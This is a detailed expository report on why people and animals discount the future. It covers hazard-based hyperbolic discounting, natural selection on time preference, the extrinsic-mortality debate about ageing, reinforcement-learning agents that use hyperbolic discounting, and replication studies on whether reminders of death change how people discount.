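Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, distinguishes discount rates tied to calendar dates from rates tied to delays. Suppose a person discounts by 10% between 2026 and 2027, 9% over the following year and 8% over the year after that. If these rates belong to calendar years, the person's plans are consistent, because each year keeps its rate as it gets closer. If they depend on delay instead, the coming year is always discounted by 10%, which makes the person's plans inconsistent over time. Two people who differ in this way may have identical discount curves today, so an experimenter has to ask again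 later to tell them apart. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, notes that every experiment he knew of had asked only once.

Sozou's agent is impatient only because of the hazard. According to Halevy, Omar Azfar extended the model in 1999 by adding an ordinary exponential preference for earlier reward, and found that the discount rate still falls with delay and decisions stay consistent.

Halevy's own theorem is more general. It concerns pure time preference, the impatience that would remain if survival and payment were certain. An agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability keeps to its plans if and only if its pure time preference is exponential, whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant. If the agent does keep to its plans, its impatience diminishes with delay exactly when the hazard it estimates falls over time.

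Halevy also counts a broken promise as a kind of death, and imagines that some promises are good and others worthless. If 15% are worthless and there is no other reason for impatience, a person should take $100 today over a promise of $110 next week, which is worth $93.50 on average. Between $100 in 52 weeks and $110 in 53 weeks, the person should wait, because the risk applies equally to both. If the $100 is there after 52 weeks, the promise was good, so the person should still wait.

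Sozou's explanation of human impatience can be tested, and *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* separates it into two assumptions. The first, which the study supports, is that people's estimate of the chance of receiving a reward falls hyperbolically with delay. The second is that people value the reward at exactly that chance times its size, so a dislike of waiting itself has no effect.

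The explanation is weaker for actual death, because the human hazard rises with age after childhood. Halevy tries to defend it with a model in which a person's hazard is θe^(bt), where b is the rate of ageing and θ is the person's unknown frailty. Surviving gives people evidence that they are less frail. If their belief about θ follows an exponential distribution, this evidence lowers their expected hazard more than ageing raises it only when the average hazard at the start exceeds b.

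Real mortality is far from meeting this condition. The American death rates in the first section rise by roughly 8% a year between about age 40 and the late eighties, so the average hazard at 40 would have to be above 8% a year, but it is about 0.2%. With a gamma distribution, a hazard that low could meet the condition only if the standard deviation of frailty were more than six times its mean. Broken promises are therefore a more plausible source of diminishing impatience in people than uncertainty about their own frailty.

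### What would produce a real reversal?

Dasgupta and Maskin argue that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of a reversal. In an example they take from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, people asked in February would rather spend seven hours on a tax return on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but as April 1 approaches they want to put it off. By then the task is still there, so the estimated chance that it will disappear has fallen. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that people in Sozou's model should be even more determined not to postpone it.

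The calculation above gives a slightly different answer. If one hazard threatens both options, learning about it doesn't change how the agent ranks them, because the original plan already allowed for what survival would reveal. If each option has a separate risk of disappearing at the same unknown rate, the agent becomes more patient than it planned to be, because the survival of both is stronger evidence that the rate is low.

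A reversal can occur if the hazard changes unexpectedly. Suppose that on day 100 the animal has to move to a new valley, where its estimate of the hazard goes back to 0.05. The 12 grams are again worth only 8.6, so it takes the 10 grams, contrary to its plan. If it had known about the move from the start, it would have planned to take the 10 grams. If it moved to a new valley every day, its chance of surviving each day would be 1/1.05, so it would discount exponentially. A new draw of the hazard therefore produces a reversal only when the agent failed to plan for it, or when it applies the same discount curve from every new starting point out of habit.

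Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation is uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose the blackbird from the first section can watch only one of two bushes. Raspberries worth 10 are due on day 10, and blackberries worth 13 are due on day 20. Crows arrive with a known hazard of 0.05 per day. At the start, each fruit has a 4% chance of ripening on any given day before it is due.

On day 0, the blackberries are worth 7.5 and the raspberries 6.8, so the bird should watch the blackberries. If neither fruit has ripened by day 8, the blackberries are worth 9.0 and the raspberries 9.1, so the bird should switch. Much of the blackberries' initial value came from the chance of an early crop, which shrinks each day without one. The raspberries' chance of an early crop shrinks too, but this matters less because they are due in two days.

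The bird's preference reverses, but this is not a mistake, because the bird does better by switching. On day 0 it would have no reason to stop itself from switching later. The result depends on the pattern of ripening. If only the raspberries could ripen early, waiting would make them less attractive relative to the blackberries.

Switching from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one becomes a mistake when rewards come at fixed times, as in the pigeon experiments that Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green pioneered. Many pigeons that first chose the larger meal switched when they could. Pecking a third key at the start removed the option to switch. Few pigeons used this key often in early rounds, but a large fraction of the frequent switchers eventually did, and then chose the larger meal. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that these birds learned to block an urge that is useful only when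 timing is uncertain.

### Hyperbolic discounting in trained agents

Fedus and colleagues tested whether hyperbolic discounting helps a trained agent that faces a hidden hazard. In their task, Pathworld, the agent chooses one path. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end, so path 4 gives a reward of 4 after 16 steps. The agent trains without the hazard but discounts rewards hyperbolically. At the start of each test episode, the simulator draws a hazard from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, and the agent may die before it reaches the end of its path. Path i then gives an average reward of i/(1 + 0.05i²).

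Standard algorithms that learn from one step to the next rely on exponential discounting. Fedus and colleagues get around this by writing the hyperbola as a weighted average of exponential curves:

1/(1 + kt) = ∫ w(γ) γ^t dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1)

where γ runs from 0 to 1. The agent learns separate values for a limited number of discount factors and adds them up with these weights. With k = 0.05, the weight is 20γ^19, so discount factors close to 1 count most.

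For each discount function, the next table shows the path with the highest value, that path's true value, and the mean squared error that Fedus and colleagues found in the values over all paths.

| Discounting | Path chosen | True value of that path | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 (correct) | 4 or 5, a tie | 2.22 | 0.002 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.025 | 6 | 2.14 | 0.814 |
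| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 3 | 2.07 | 0.493 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.281 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 7 | 2.03 | 2.288 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.975 | 4 | 2.22 | 0.566 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 3 | 2.07 | 1.461 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 2 | 1.67 | 2.253 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.75 | 1 | 0.95 | 2.809 |

A designer who matched γ to the average hazard would set it to about 0.95, and the agent would choose path 3, which is too short. With γ = 0.975, which corresponds to half the average hazard, the agent chooses one of the two best paths but still misjudges the others. If only paths 1 and 10 were open, it would value them at 0.98 and 0.80 and choose path 1, although their true values are 0.95 and 1.67.

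Fedus and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic discounting is more robust than exponential discounting even when k is wrong. Most of their comparisons support this, but a well-chosen γ of 0.975 gives a smaller error than a k that is half its correct value. When they drew the hazards from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent had an error of 0.235, slightly below the 0.266 for γ = 0.975 and far below the 4.029 for the poorly chosen γ = 0.99.

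The problem of updating also doesn't arise in Pathworld, because the agent chooses only once. In a longer task, the agent should lower its estimate of the hazard as it survives, so its best action can depend on how much time has passed. Schultheis and colleagues object that Fedus and colleagues' method produces a fixed policy, which cannot change with elapsed time. An agent that applied the original hyperbola at every step would behave as if each episode had just begun, and could abandon plans that were still right. Schultheis and colleagues instead make the agent's values depend explicitly on elapsed time.

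Fedus and colleagues then added their method to Rainbow, a strong learning algorithm for Atari video games. The new agent learned values for many discount factors and acted on their hyperbolic combination. It did better than the original on 14 of 19 games, with three training runs per game. But a version that learned the same values and acted on a single exponential discount did nearly as well, and the difference was not significant. The improvement therefore came from learning values over several horizons at once, which seems to give the network a more useful representation of the game.

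Learning several horizons also improved a simpler algorithm, C51, on 9 of 10 games. Combining it with the component of Rainbow that replays surprising experiences more often lowered scores on 4 of the 10 games. Fedus and colleagues were not surprised that hyperbolic choices brought no further benefit, since these games contain little of the uncertain hazard that would make such choices worthwhile.

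## Does natural selection set time preference at the death rate?

The agents in the earlier sections maximise the average total of their rewards. Natural selection instead favours lineages that make up a growing share of the population. In a growing population, an offspring born next year makes up a smaller share of the population than one born today, even if its parent is certain to survive until then. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, make this objection to both Sozou's model and Dasgupta and Maskin's. In their model, animals in a growing population should discount the future even if waiting carries no risk.

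To see how growth and death combine, take a population of females that reproduce without males. Let s(a) be the chance that a newborn survives to age a, and b(a) the average number of births to a female of that age. This year's births, B(t), come from mothers born one year ago, two years ago and so on:

B(t) = Σ B(t − a) s(a) b(a)

Once the population grows steadily at rate r, the number of births a years ago was e^(−ra) times this year's number. Dividing both sides by B(t) gives the Euler–Lotka equation:

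1 = Σ e^(−ra) s(a) b(a)

If the hazard rate λ is the same at every age, s(a) is e^(−λa), and

1 = Σ e^(−(r + λ)a) b(a)

A birth at age a therefore has the weight e^(−(r + λ)a), which is exponential discounting at the population growth rate r plus the death rate λ. If the population grows by 2% a year and 4% of adults die each year, a female that gives up one birth now must have about 1.06 births next year if she survives, to leave as many descendants in the long run. The geneticist R. A. Fisher described the growth rate in this equation as an interest rate on births (quoted in Collins, *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*).

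### What rates do the models predict?

The death rate plays no part in one of the first economic models of this kind. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, ask how much each generation should save for the next. Each generation lives for one period, so nobody waits for a reward within their own life. If the population doubles every generation, savings have to provide for twice as many people, so saving is worthwhile only if the amount saved at least doubles. Selection therefore sets the discount rate equal to the rate of population growth. In a constant population, people give later generations the same weight as their own.

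Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, reports that Hansson and Stuart used European population growth since 1500 to estimate this rate at between zero and a few per cent a year. Collins points out that the upper figure assumes preferences can evolve fast enough to follow a few centuries of growth. Over most of human history, growth was close to zero, so the predicted rate was too.

Hansson and Stuart treat children as genetic copies of their parents. Four years later Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, allowed for the fact that a daughter shares only half of her mother's genes. Suppose a mother gives up something that would help her survive, and her daughter receives a larger benefit when she reaches the age her mother is now. This happens one generation later, after T years. The benefit has to be twice as large because of the halved relatedness, and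 larger again by a factor of e^(rT) because the population has grown. The annual discount rate is then

(ln 2)/T + r

With no population growth and Taiwan's 1906 generation length of 28.9 years, this comes to 2.4% a year, which Rogers considers close to long-term real interest rates.

The death rate is missing from this formula too. Rogers tested whether it mattered in a fuller model, in which a delayed benefit goes to whichever of the investor and their descendants can use it best. He compared two populations with the same pattern of fertility by age but female life expectancies of 20 and 80 years, and their discount curves were almost the same. He explains that a population with high mortality can stay constant only if its members have many children, which makes it more valuable to keep any one of them alive. A benefit that can pass to a descendant also isn't lost when the investor dies.

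Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, support Rogers's approach but reject his 2%. They note that Rogers ignores the chance that the daughter dies before the benefit arrives. A mother of 20 can save for her newborn daughter to use at 20, and a mother of 30 can save for hers to use at 30. The formula requires an interest rate of 3.5% in the first case and 2.3% in the second, so a single market rate cannot match both. Rogers also values all offspring of the same age equally, although some receive more from their mothers than others. In their own example, the rate at which a mother should trade her survival for her child's depends on how much resources improve survival at each age, and no simple formula gives it.

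Robson and Samuelson consider trade-offs within a single life and get a discount rate of r + λ, as in the derivation above. They cite estimates that annual mortality among human ancestors rose from about 1% at age ten to 4% at sixty, while population growth averaged roughly zero. The predicted discount rate is therefore about 1% to 4% a year over those ages, well below the 12% to 20% that some studies estimate for living people.

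Part of the gap may come from risks that affect everyone at once, such as droughts and epidemics. Suppose a population doubles in good years and halves in bad ones, and both are equally common. Its size is multiplied by 1.25 in the average year, but one good year and one bad year together return it to its original size. Collins (2013), in *Impatience and aggregate risk*, compares this pattern to the teeth of a saw, with long rises and sudden drops. A drop that kills the same fraction at every age doesn't change the relative size of two lineages. But a lineage that bred late has missed some of the growth in the good years, so selection favours discounting at a rate that reflects that growth.

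Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a numerical example. They suppose that women have a 15% chance of bearing a daughter in each year from age 15 to 45, a figure based on the Ache, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay. If nobody died before 45, the population would grow by about 5.5% a year. Long-run growth falls to zero if about 2% of people die in an ordinary year and a catastrophe with an annual probability of 1% kills 97% of the population.

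The catastrophe adds only about one percentage point to a person's average annual risk of death, but it lowers long-run growth by about 3.5 points. Selection favours a discount rate of 5.5%, whereas adding average mortality to average growth gives about 3%. The favoured rate is the rate at which the population would grow if nobody died, so it depends only on fertility. Mortality affects it indirectly, because a population with more deaths needs more births to persist.

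Robson and Robalino support the idea of severe catastrophes with DNA evidence that the number of human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 a little under a million years ago, and stayed there for about 100,000 years. That was a single episode, but their model requires a comparable disaster every century on average, or the death of half the population every 20 years. Neither version explains discount rates of 12% to 20%, and Robson and Robalino suspect that some laboratory experiments measure both impatience and difficulty in thinking about delayed payments.

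### How should patience change with age?

A constant hazard gives the same discount rate at every age, but fertility and mortality both vary over a lifetime. In Rogers's calculations, a 20-year-old woman should discount by 5.9% a year over the next five years, but by only 0.7% a year between ages 35 and 40. A benefit at 40 is worth about half as much to her as the same benefit at 20. Young adults should be the least patient, because their remaining capacity to have children is about to decline.

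This discount curve is far from exponential, but it does not cause preference reversals, because the rates depend on age, much as the rates in Rasmusen's example depend on the calendar year, and not on the delay. Robson and Samuelson find that when shared disasters affect age groups slightly differently, discount rates fall with age under plausible conditions, also without reversals. Another version of their model gives rates that rise.

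Other models predict that impatience increases late in life. Peter Sozou and Robert Seymour let natural selection shape fertility and mortality as well as patience. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* (Chu, Chien and Lee, 2008) reports that they concluded discount rates should rise in old age, as fertility falls faster and mortality climbs. Chu and colleagues add the energy that an animal needs to grow. A young animal that eats now becomes larger and can gather more food later, so early food brings a compounding return. The young animal's discount rate depends only on this return. After maturity, growth stops, and the discount rate depends on survival, population growth and the energy that offspring require. The model predicts a U-shape, with impatience highest among the young and the old.

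The models therefore make different predictions about old people. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) finds that the old may be "too patient" once parents can pass resources to their children. *Differential Effects of Fundamental and Longitudinal Life History Trade-Offs on Delay Discounting* (Lu, Lu and Lu, 2022) reports a U-shaped relationship between age and delay discounting among 242 Chinese participants.

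Sozou and Seymour also concluded that animals should be less patient if they evolved under a higher unavoidable death rate. Whether this is true depends on what stops the population from growing.

### Why extra deaths can leave the discount unchanged

Suppose a new predator adds m to the hazard rate at every age and nothing else changes. Let r′ be the new growth rate. The Euler–Lotka equation becomes

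1 = Σ e^(−(r′ + λ + m)a) b(a)

The births b(a) are the same as before, so the sum can equal 1 only if the exponent is also the same as before. This means that

r′ + λ + m = r + λ, so r′ = r − m

The rise in mortality lowers population growth by the same amount, so the discount rate, which is the sum of mortality and growth, doesn't change. If mortality rises from 4% to 9% a year, growth falls from 2% to −3%, and the discount rate stays at 6%.

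An animal cannot protect its lineage from the predator by breeding early, because its offspring then face the predator too. If it breeds this year, its young have to survive the same danger until next year that it would have faced by waiting. The earlier example of 10 or 12 grams of food left this out, because it counted the food as a secure gain once the animal had eaten it.

This cancellation is central to a long dispute about ageing. In 1957 the biologist George Williams argued that a higher death rate among adults favours faster ageing and shorter lives, because repairing the body benefits an animal only if it survives. Later biologists applied the argument to extrinsic mortality, which they usually modelled as an extra hazard equal at all ages. Moorad, Promislow and Silvertown respond in *Evolutionary Ecology of Senescence and a Reassessment of Williams’ ‘Extrinsic Mortality’ Hypothesis*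 that such a hazard has no effect on selection for ageing or any other trait. Fewer individuals reach old age, but the population also grows more slowly, which makes offspring born late in life more valuable, and the two effects cancel exactly.

de Vries, Galipaud and Kokko (2023), in *Extrinsic mortality and senescence*, illustrate this with an imaginary mouse and bat that both have five offspring each time they breed. The mouse has a 20% chance of surviving to its first breeding season and, if its body lasts, another 20% chance of reaching a second. For the bat, which can fly away from danger, both chances are 60%. A second season raises the mouse's average lifetime offspring from 1 to 1.2 and the bat's from 3 to 4.8. The bat seems to have three times as much to gain from a durable body.

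But the bat population multiplies by about 3.5 each season, against 1.17 for the mice, so delaying an offspring by a season reduces its share of the future population much more in bats. Measured by population growth, a second season is worth the same to both species. It raises the growth factor by 17%, from 1 to 1.17 for mice and from 3 to 3.51 for bats.

### What stops the population from growing?

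No population can more than triple every season for long, because crowding eventually reduces survival or births. The effect of extra mortality depends on which of the two crowding reduces. The next table uses the Euler–Lotka equation to show, for the mouse and the bat, how much an offspring next season is worth compared with one this season. This relative value is the chance of surviving the season divided by the growth factor.

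| Effect of crowding | Mouse | Bat |
|---|---|---|
| None, so both populations keep growing | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Lower survival by the same factor at every age, until growth stops | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Fewer offspring, until growth stops | 0.20 | 0.60 |

In the second row, crowding kills bats until only 17% survive each season, the same as for mice. Because bats can escape predators, more of them die from crowding instead. In the last row, crowding reduces births but doesn't affect survival. Population growth is zero in both species, so the discount depends only on the death rate, as in the simple argument at the start of the report. Bats should then be much more patient than mice and invest more in a durable body, as Williams predicted.

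Crowding can also produce the opposite result. Suppose adult birds have five chicks a year, a chick has a 10% chance of surviving to breed, and crowding affects only adult survival. Each adult produces half a breeding bird per year, so the population is stable when 50% of adults survive each year. Now a new danger lowers chick survival to 9% and initially kills more adults as well. The population shrinks, which eases crowding until adult survival reaches 55% and the population is stable again. Adults now survive at a higher rate than before the danger appeared, so they should discount less.

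De Vries and colleagues simulated ten forms of population regulation and found that high extrinsic mortality favoured fast lives when crowding reduced births or the survival of the young, and slow lives when crowding reduced the survival of older animals. In *Does extrinsic mortality accelerate the pace of life?*, Jean-Baptiste André and François Rousset likewise find that extrinsic mortality can speed up life by changing competition in a crowded population, rather than by leaving animals little time to reproduce. *Extrinsic mortality can shape life-history traits, including senescence* (2018) defends Williams more strongly, arguing that the cancellation applies only in a narrow range of ecological conditions.

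The two sides agree on more of the mathematics than their language suggests. Moorad and colleagues accept that crowding can turn a hazard that is equal at all ages into one that changes survival more at some ages than at others. They call the resulting mortality age-specific, while their opponents still count it as an effect of extrinsic mortality. The remaining question is an empirical one about how crowding works in each species. PCI Evolutionary Biology, a peer-review service, notes in its recommendation of de Vries and colleagues' paper that this is often hard to measure in the field.

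### What happened when death rates differed?

Biologists have tested Williams's prediction mostly by measuring ageing and the timing of reproduction. These measurements are indirect evidence about discounting, because a preference for early reproduction is only one way an animal can give less weight to the future.

Stephen Stearns and colleagues bred fruit flies at constant population density, killing adults at a high rate in some lines and a low rate in others. Moorad and colleagues report that lifespans differed by 7% after 50 generations. Flies from the high-mortality lines lived shorter lives, as Williams predicted, and they also developed faster and reached their peak of egg-laying earlier. But the experimenters killed only adults, so the extra hazard was not equal at all ages, and a fly that laid eggs early produced offspring that were temporarily safe from it. The result therefore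 supports Williams's original argument about adult deaths but not the later version about a hazard that is equal at all ages.

David Reznick and colleagues studied guppies from streams in Trinidad with different levels of predation. They raised the fish in the laboratory so that any differences between the populations would be inherited. Guppies from the more dangerous streams matured earlier and invested more in reproduction, but they did not die or stop reproducing earlier. Only their swimming ability declined sooner. A preference for early reproduction can therefore evolve without generally faster ageing, so lifespan is a poor measure of patience.

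In an experiment with the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis remanei*, Hwei-yen Chen and Alexei Maklakov varied both the rate and the cause of death. Higher mortality led to the evolution of shorter lives when they killed worms at random, but longer lives when they used heat. Hardier worms were more likely to survive the heat, so this hazard was not extrinsic. As with the careful and risky policies in the second section, an agent that can reduce a danger may do best by investing in survival.

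Field comparisons are just as mixed. Moorad and colleagues review a study of the water flea *Daphnia ambigua* that found no difference in lifespan between lakes with more and less fish predation. They attribute this to predation not changing the relative risk at different ages. But African killifish from pools that dry up sooner live shorter lives and age faster. Drying kills the adults, but their young survive in a dormant stage. Breeding before the pool dries up therefore protects the lineage, whereas breeding before a predator arrives does not if the predator eats young and old alike.

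Comparisons between species often seem to support Williams. Flying and tree-dwelling vertebrates tend to live longer than others of their size, and chemically protected amphibians live longer than unprotected ones. Venomous snakes, however, do not outlive other snakes. Moorad and colleagues explain many of the longer lives by supposing that flight or poison protects adults more than juveniles. This would fit the mathematics, but in most of these cases they say only that their explanation requires it, and have no measurements of the ages at which animals died. De Vries and colleagues suggest treating the pattern as indirect evidence that crowding mainly harms the young. That also needs independent measurements, because otherwise the pattern would be the only evidence for the assumption used to explain it.

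### Can impatience evolve without any risk?

Waiting can be a disadvantage even if the reward is certain to arrive, as it was for the blackbird beside its bush. Mell, Baumard and André (2019) model this disadvantage in *Time is money*. An individual has capital w, such as muscle, a shelter or savings, and produces p(w) resources a year. It can turn these resources into more capital or into offspring. More capital always raises production, but each additional unit raises it by less. They assume that crowding limits the population by reducing fertility, so selection favours individuals that have the most offspring over their lifetimes.

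The best strategy is to put everything into capital until maturity and everything into reproduction after that. Suppose for simplicity that capital affects production but not the death rate. During growth, a small amount of extra capital raises annual production by p′(w) per unit. The individual reinvests this production, so the extra capital compounds at the rate p′(w). If a resource arrives a year late, the individual loses a year of compounding, so its discount rate is p′(w).

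The death rate does not appear in this discount rate, even when the individual may die young, because an individual that dies before maturity leaves no offspring whether the resource came early or late. The risk of dying during the wait therefore affects both options equally. After maturity, the individual turns each resource directly into offspring and should discount at the death rate λ. It should stop growing when p′(w) falls to λ, because more capital would no longer make up for the delay in reproduction.

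For example, let p(w) = √w, so that p′(w) = 1/(2√w), and let the death rate be 5% a year. An individual with 1 unit of capital should discount at 50% a year. The rate falls to 10% at 25 units and to 5% at 100 units, when the individual matures. The discount rate falls to the death rate only at maturity and is much higher for most of the individual's growth, so anyone who knew only the death rate would seriously underestimate a growing animal's impatience.

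Mell and colleagues use the model to explain why people in poverty often discount steeply. People who start with little capital gain more from each additional unit, so they lose more by waiting. But poverty can also mean living where investment brings little return, which the model predicts would make people more patient. Mell and colleagues conclude from the observed impatience that poverty usually means low starting capital. That inference is circular without independent evidence, which researchers could get by measuring people's assets and returns separately.

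The prediction also depends on diminishing returns. Mell and colleagues describe a person living on the street who urgently needs enough money for somewhere to stay. But if a room requires a $500 deposit, the first $100 may help much less than the last $100. Someone with $100 might do better to wait for a larger payment than to take a small one now.

### A fixed rate or a rule that responds to danger?

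The models so far give the discount rate that selection would favour in one kind of environment. If conditions vary, selection could produce a fixed rate that suits the average, or a rule that adjusts the rate to signs of danger. An animal that grows up somewhere safer than its ancestors did would be as impatient as they were if its rate were fixed, but more patient if it followed such a rule.

Robson and Robalino show why a lineage that follows a rule for adjusting its behaviour to the environment can outgrow one whose behaviour is fixed. In a simple version of their model, every female survives to breed at ages one and two, and the environment occasionally switches between two states. Suppose that when her behaviour suits the current state, she has 0.6 daughters at each age in the first state and 0.5 in the second, and that she has 0.4 in either state when it doesn't. If the two states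 are equally common, a lineage that always behaves as if it were in the first state shrinks by about 1% per period in the long run, and one that always behaves as if it were in the second shrinks by about 7%. A lineage that recognises the state and switches its behaviour to match grows by about 6%.

The calculation assumes that switches are rare enough for the population to settle into steady growth between them, and that females can tell which state they are in. The rule can evolve only if the lineage has met both states many times. Mell and colleagues similarly conclude that in variable environments, when crowding acts through fertility, selection favours individuals that do as well as possible in whichever environment they are in.

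How a rule should respond to a cue of danger also depends on who is in danger. If a hazard rises equally for the whole population, young and old alike, the cancellation applies and the rule should ignore the rise, unless crowding changes the result. A rise in one individual's hazard does not cancel, because it does not make the population shrink. Suppose a bird in a stable population settles near a hawk's nest, where its hazard rises from 0.2 to 0.4 a year, but its young will disperse to places with the usual hazard. The bird's discount rate then rises by the full increase in its death rate, and an offspring next year falls in value from 82% of an offspring this year to 67%.

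A well-adapted rule would therefore respond most strongly to dangers that threaten the animal itself but not its offspring. If animals cannot easily distinguish these dangers from others, natural selection may have produced a cruder rule, such as greater impatience after any sign of danger. When biologists raise animals from dangerous and safe places under the same conditions, as with the guppies, any differences that remain are evidence of inherited timing. To learn whether the same animals would also change their behaviour on meeting a predator, experimenters have to vary the danger within an animal's lifetime.

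## Do animals and people in greater danger discount more steeply?

People discount far more steeply than their risk of dying can justify. Mell and colleagues cite data from 53 countries in which people discounted by 46% over a year, while the average risk of dying in that year was 0.148%. They also cite a calculation that mortality accounts for only 0.13% of the discounting.

The 0.13% is correct if 46% is the share of its value that a payment keeps after a year. A person would then want about $217 next year in place of $100 now, and the risk of death accounts for about 15 cents of the extra $117. If 46% is the share lost, the person would want about $185, and the risk of death accounts for 0.17% of the extra. Comparing hazard rates instead of sums of money gives 0.19% or 0.24%. By every measure, the risk of death explains less than a quarter of one percent of the discounting. Someone who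 valued next year's money at 46% of its face value purely because of the risk of death would have to expect to live only about 15 more months.

The same check works for other studies, because the formula from the first section, 1 − V/V′, gives the risk of dying that would justify taking a smaller reward V now over a larger reward V′ later. *Cross-country relationships between life expectancy, intertemporal choice and age at first birth* (Bulley and Pepper, 2017) uses a survey that offered students $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month. In *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting* (Kelley and Schmeichel, 2015), American students in the control group wanted $72.84 in three months in place of $50 now. *Temporal Discounting Is Associated with an Increased Risk of Mortality* (Boyle, Yu and colleagues, 2013) tested 406 Americans with an average age of 83, whose average discount rate implies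 wanting about $1,450 in a year in place of $1,000 now.

| Choice | Risk of death that would justify it | Approximate actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Students who take $3,400 this month over $3,800 next month | 10.5% in a month | 0.01% |
| American students who want $72.84 in three months for $50 now | 31% in three months | Below 0.05% |
| People in 53 countries who want $217 in a year for $100 now | 54% in a year | 0.15% |
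| Americans averaging 83 years old who want $1,450 in a year for $1,000 now | 31% in a year | 4% |

The 4% comes from 62 deaths among the 406 older people over an average of 3.6 years. At that age, mortality explains about a tenth of the discounting, a much larger share than among students. The risk of death rises steeply at those ages, but Boyle and colleagues found no significant relationship between age and discounting within their group.

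Overestimating the risk of death could explain young people's discounting only if they overestimated it several hundredfold. People's preferences may have evolved when death was more common, but even the ancestral death rates in the last section would justify asking for only $101 to $104 next year in place of $100 now.

Danger could still change a discount rate even if most of the rate has other causes. A crude evolved rule like those described in the last section could make people respond to signs of danger much more strongly than the danger warrants.

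### Why do animals discount over seconds?

Animals in laboratory experiments discount much faster than people. Suppose a pigeon values grain half as much if it has to wait five seconds for it, which is not unusual. If the risk of death explained this, the pigeon would have a 50% chance of dying every five seconds and could expect to live for about seven seconds.

Living in a more dangerous place barely reduces the value of food that is seconds away. If a bird's hazard rate doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 a year, the increase reduces the value of food ten seconds away by less than one ten-millionth.

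A better explanation is that an animal makes many such choices in a day, and while it waits for one meal it cannot look for the next. Suppose a meal of size A takes a time t to arrive, and the animal then needs a further time τ to eat it and find another. Its rate of feeding is

A/(τ + t) = (1/τ) × A/(1 + t/τ)

The factor 1/τ is the same for every meal, so it does not affect the ranking. An animal that maximises its rate of feeding therefore ranks meals exactly as a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1/τ would. If τ is five seconds, a meal that takes five seconds to arrive is worth half as much as an immediate one, even if the animal is certain to get it.

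Under this explanation, patience depends on how quickly the animal can find more food. Suppose a bird can have 2 grams now or 4 grams after ten seconds, and τ is the time it takes to find the next meal. If τ is five seconds, the small meal gives 0.4 grams per second and the large one 0.27, so the bird should take the small meal and move on. If τ is a minute, the small meal gives 0.033 grams per second and the large one 0.057, so the bird should wait.

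Many laboratory experiments add a pause after the smaller meal, so both options take the same total time. The larger meal then provides more food per minute, but birds often choose the smaller one anyway. They may be following a rule that works in the wild, where a bird that eats sooner can usually start searching again sooner.

Predators could still affect these choices, for example if a bird has to wait in the open. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary the danger while keeping the rate of feeding the same. The experiments on fruit flies and guppies in the last section did not offer the animals this kind of choice.

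### Do reminders of death make people impatient?

Experimenters cannot ethically put people in danger, but they can remind them of death. A reminder does not change anyone's chance of living to collect a payment in three months, so if it changes people's choices, they must be responding to a cue.

In *The Influence of Mortality and Socioeconomic Status on Risk and Delayed Rewards*, Griskevicius, Tybur and colleagues (2011) gave some of 71 American students a fake *New York Times* article about growing violence and death, while the others read nothing. All then made seven choices between $100 tomorrow and a sum from $110 to $170 in 90 days. After reading the article, students who said they had grown up relatively poor chose the later sum less often, and those who said they had grown up relatively wealthy chose it more often. The same pattern appeared in a further experiment with 44 students,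 which asked about family income during childhood.

The statistical evidence was weak, especially in the experiment with 71 students. The difference between how the poorer and wealthier students responded had a p-value of 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. Griskevicius and colleagues used a directed test, which makes it easier for results in the predicted direction to meet the threshold. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.08.

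The simple version of the mortality hypothesis predicts that danger makes people impatient. Among students from poorer backgrounds, this effect was not statistically significant in either experiment (p = 0.06 and 0.08). There was somewhat better evidence that students from wealthier backgrounds became more patient. Griskevicius and colleagues had predicted that the two groups would respond differently, based on their earlier experiments on when people want to have children, but they say the reasons for the difference are unclear.

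In *The influence of mortality and socioeconomic status on risk and delayed rewards*, Pepper, Corby and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment three times in Britain, with 72 students and two online groups of 159 and 162 people. Together, the three samples were more than five times as large as the original one. The researchers preregistered their plans and rewrote the article for British readers, replacing shootings with stabbings. Childhood background made no significant difference to the article's effect in any of the three experiments, or when they pooled the results.

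In a pilot study, the British article made the world seem about as dangerous as the original American version had, but less uncertain. Readers rated its effect on uncertainty at 3.7 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for the original. A response that depends more on uncertainty than on danger might therefore have been harder to detect. But in the third experiment, readers who came away thinking the world was becoming more dangerous tended, if anything, to be more patient.

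Kelley and Schmeichel had 118 students write about either their own deaths or a painful dental procedure, and then choose between $50 now and sums of up to $100 in three months. The students who wrote about death wanted $66.67 in three months in place of $50 now, while those who wrote about dental pain wanted $72.84, so thinking about death apparently made students more patient.

Tunney and Raybould (2022), in *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*, failed to replicate this result in an online experiment with 189 people, which they had also preregistered. People who had written about death were slightly less patient, the opposite of the earlier result, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.088).

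Tunney and Raybould also found an error in the original discount rates. Students who refused even $100 in three months had been scored as extremely patient. Correcting this made the difference in the original data larger than Kelley and Schmeichel had reported, so the error does not explain why the replication failed.

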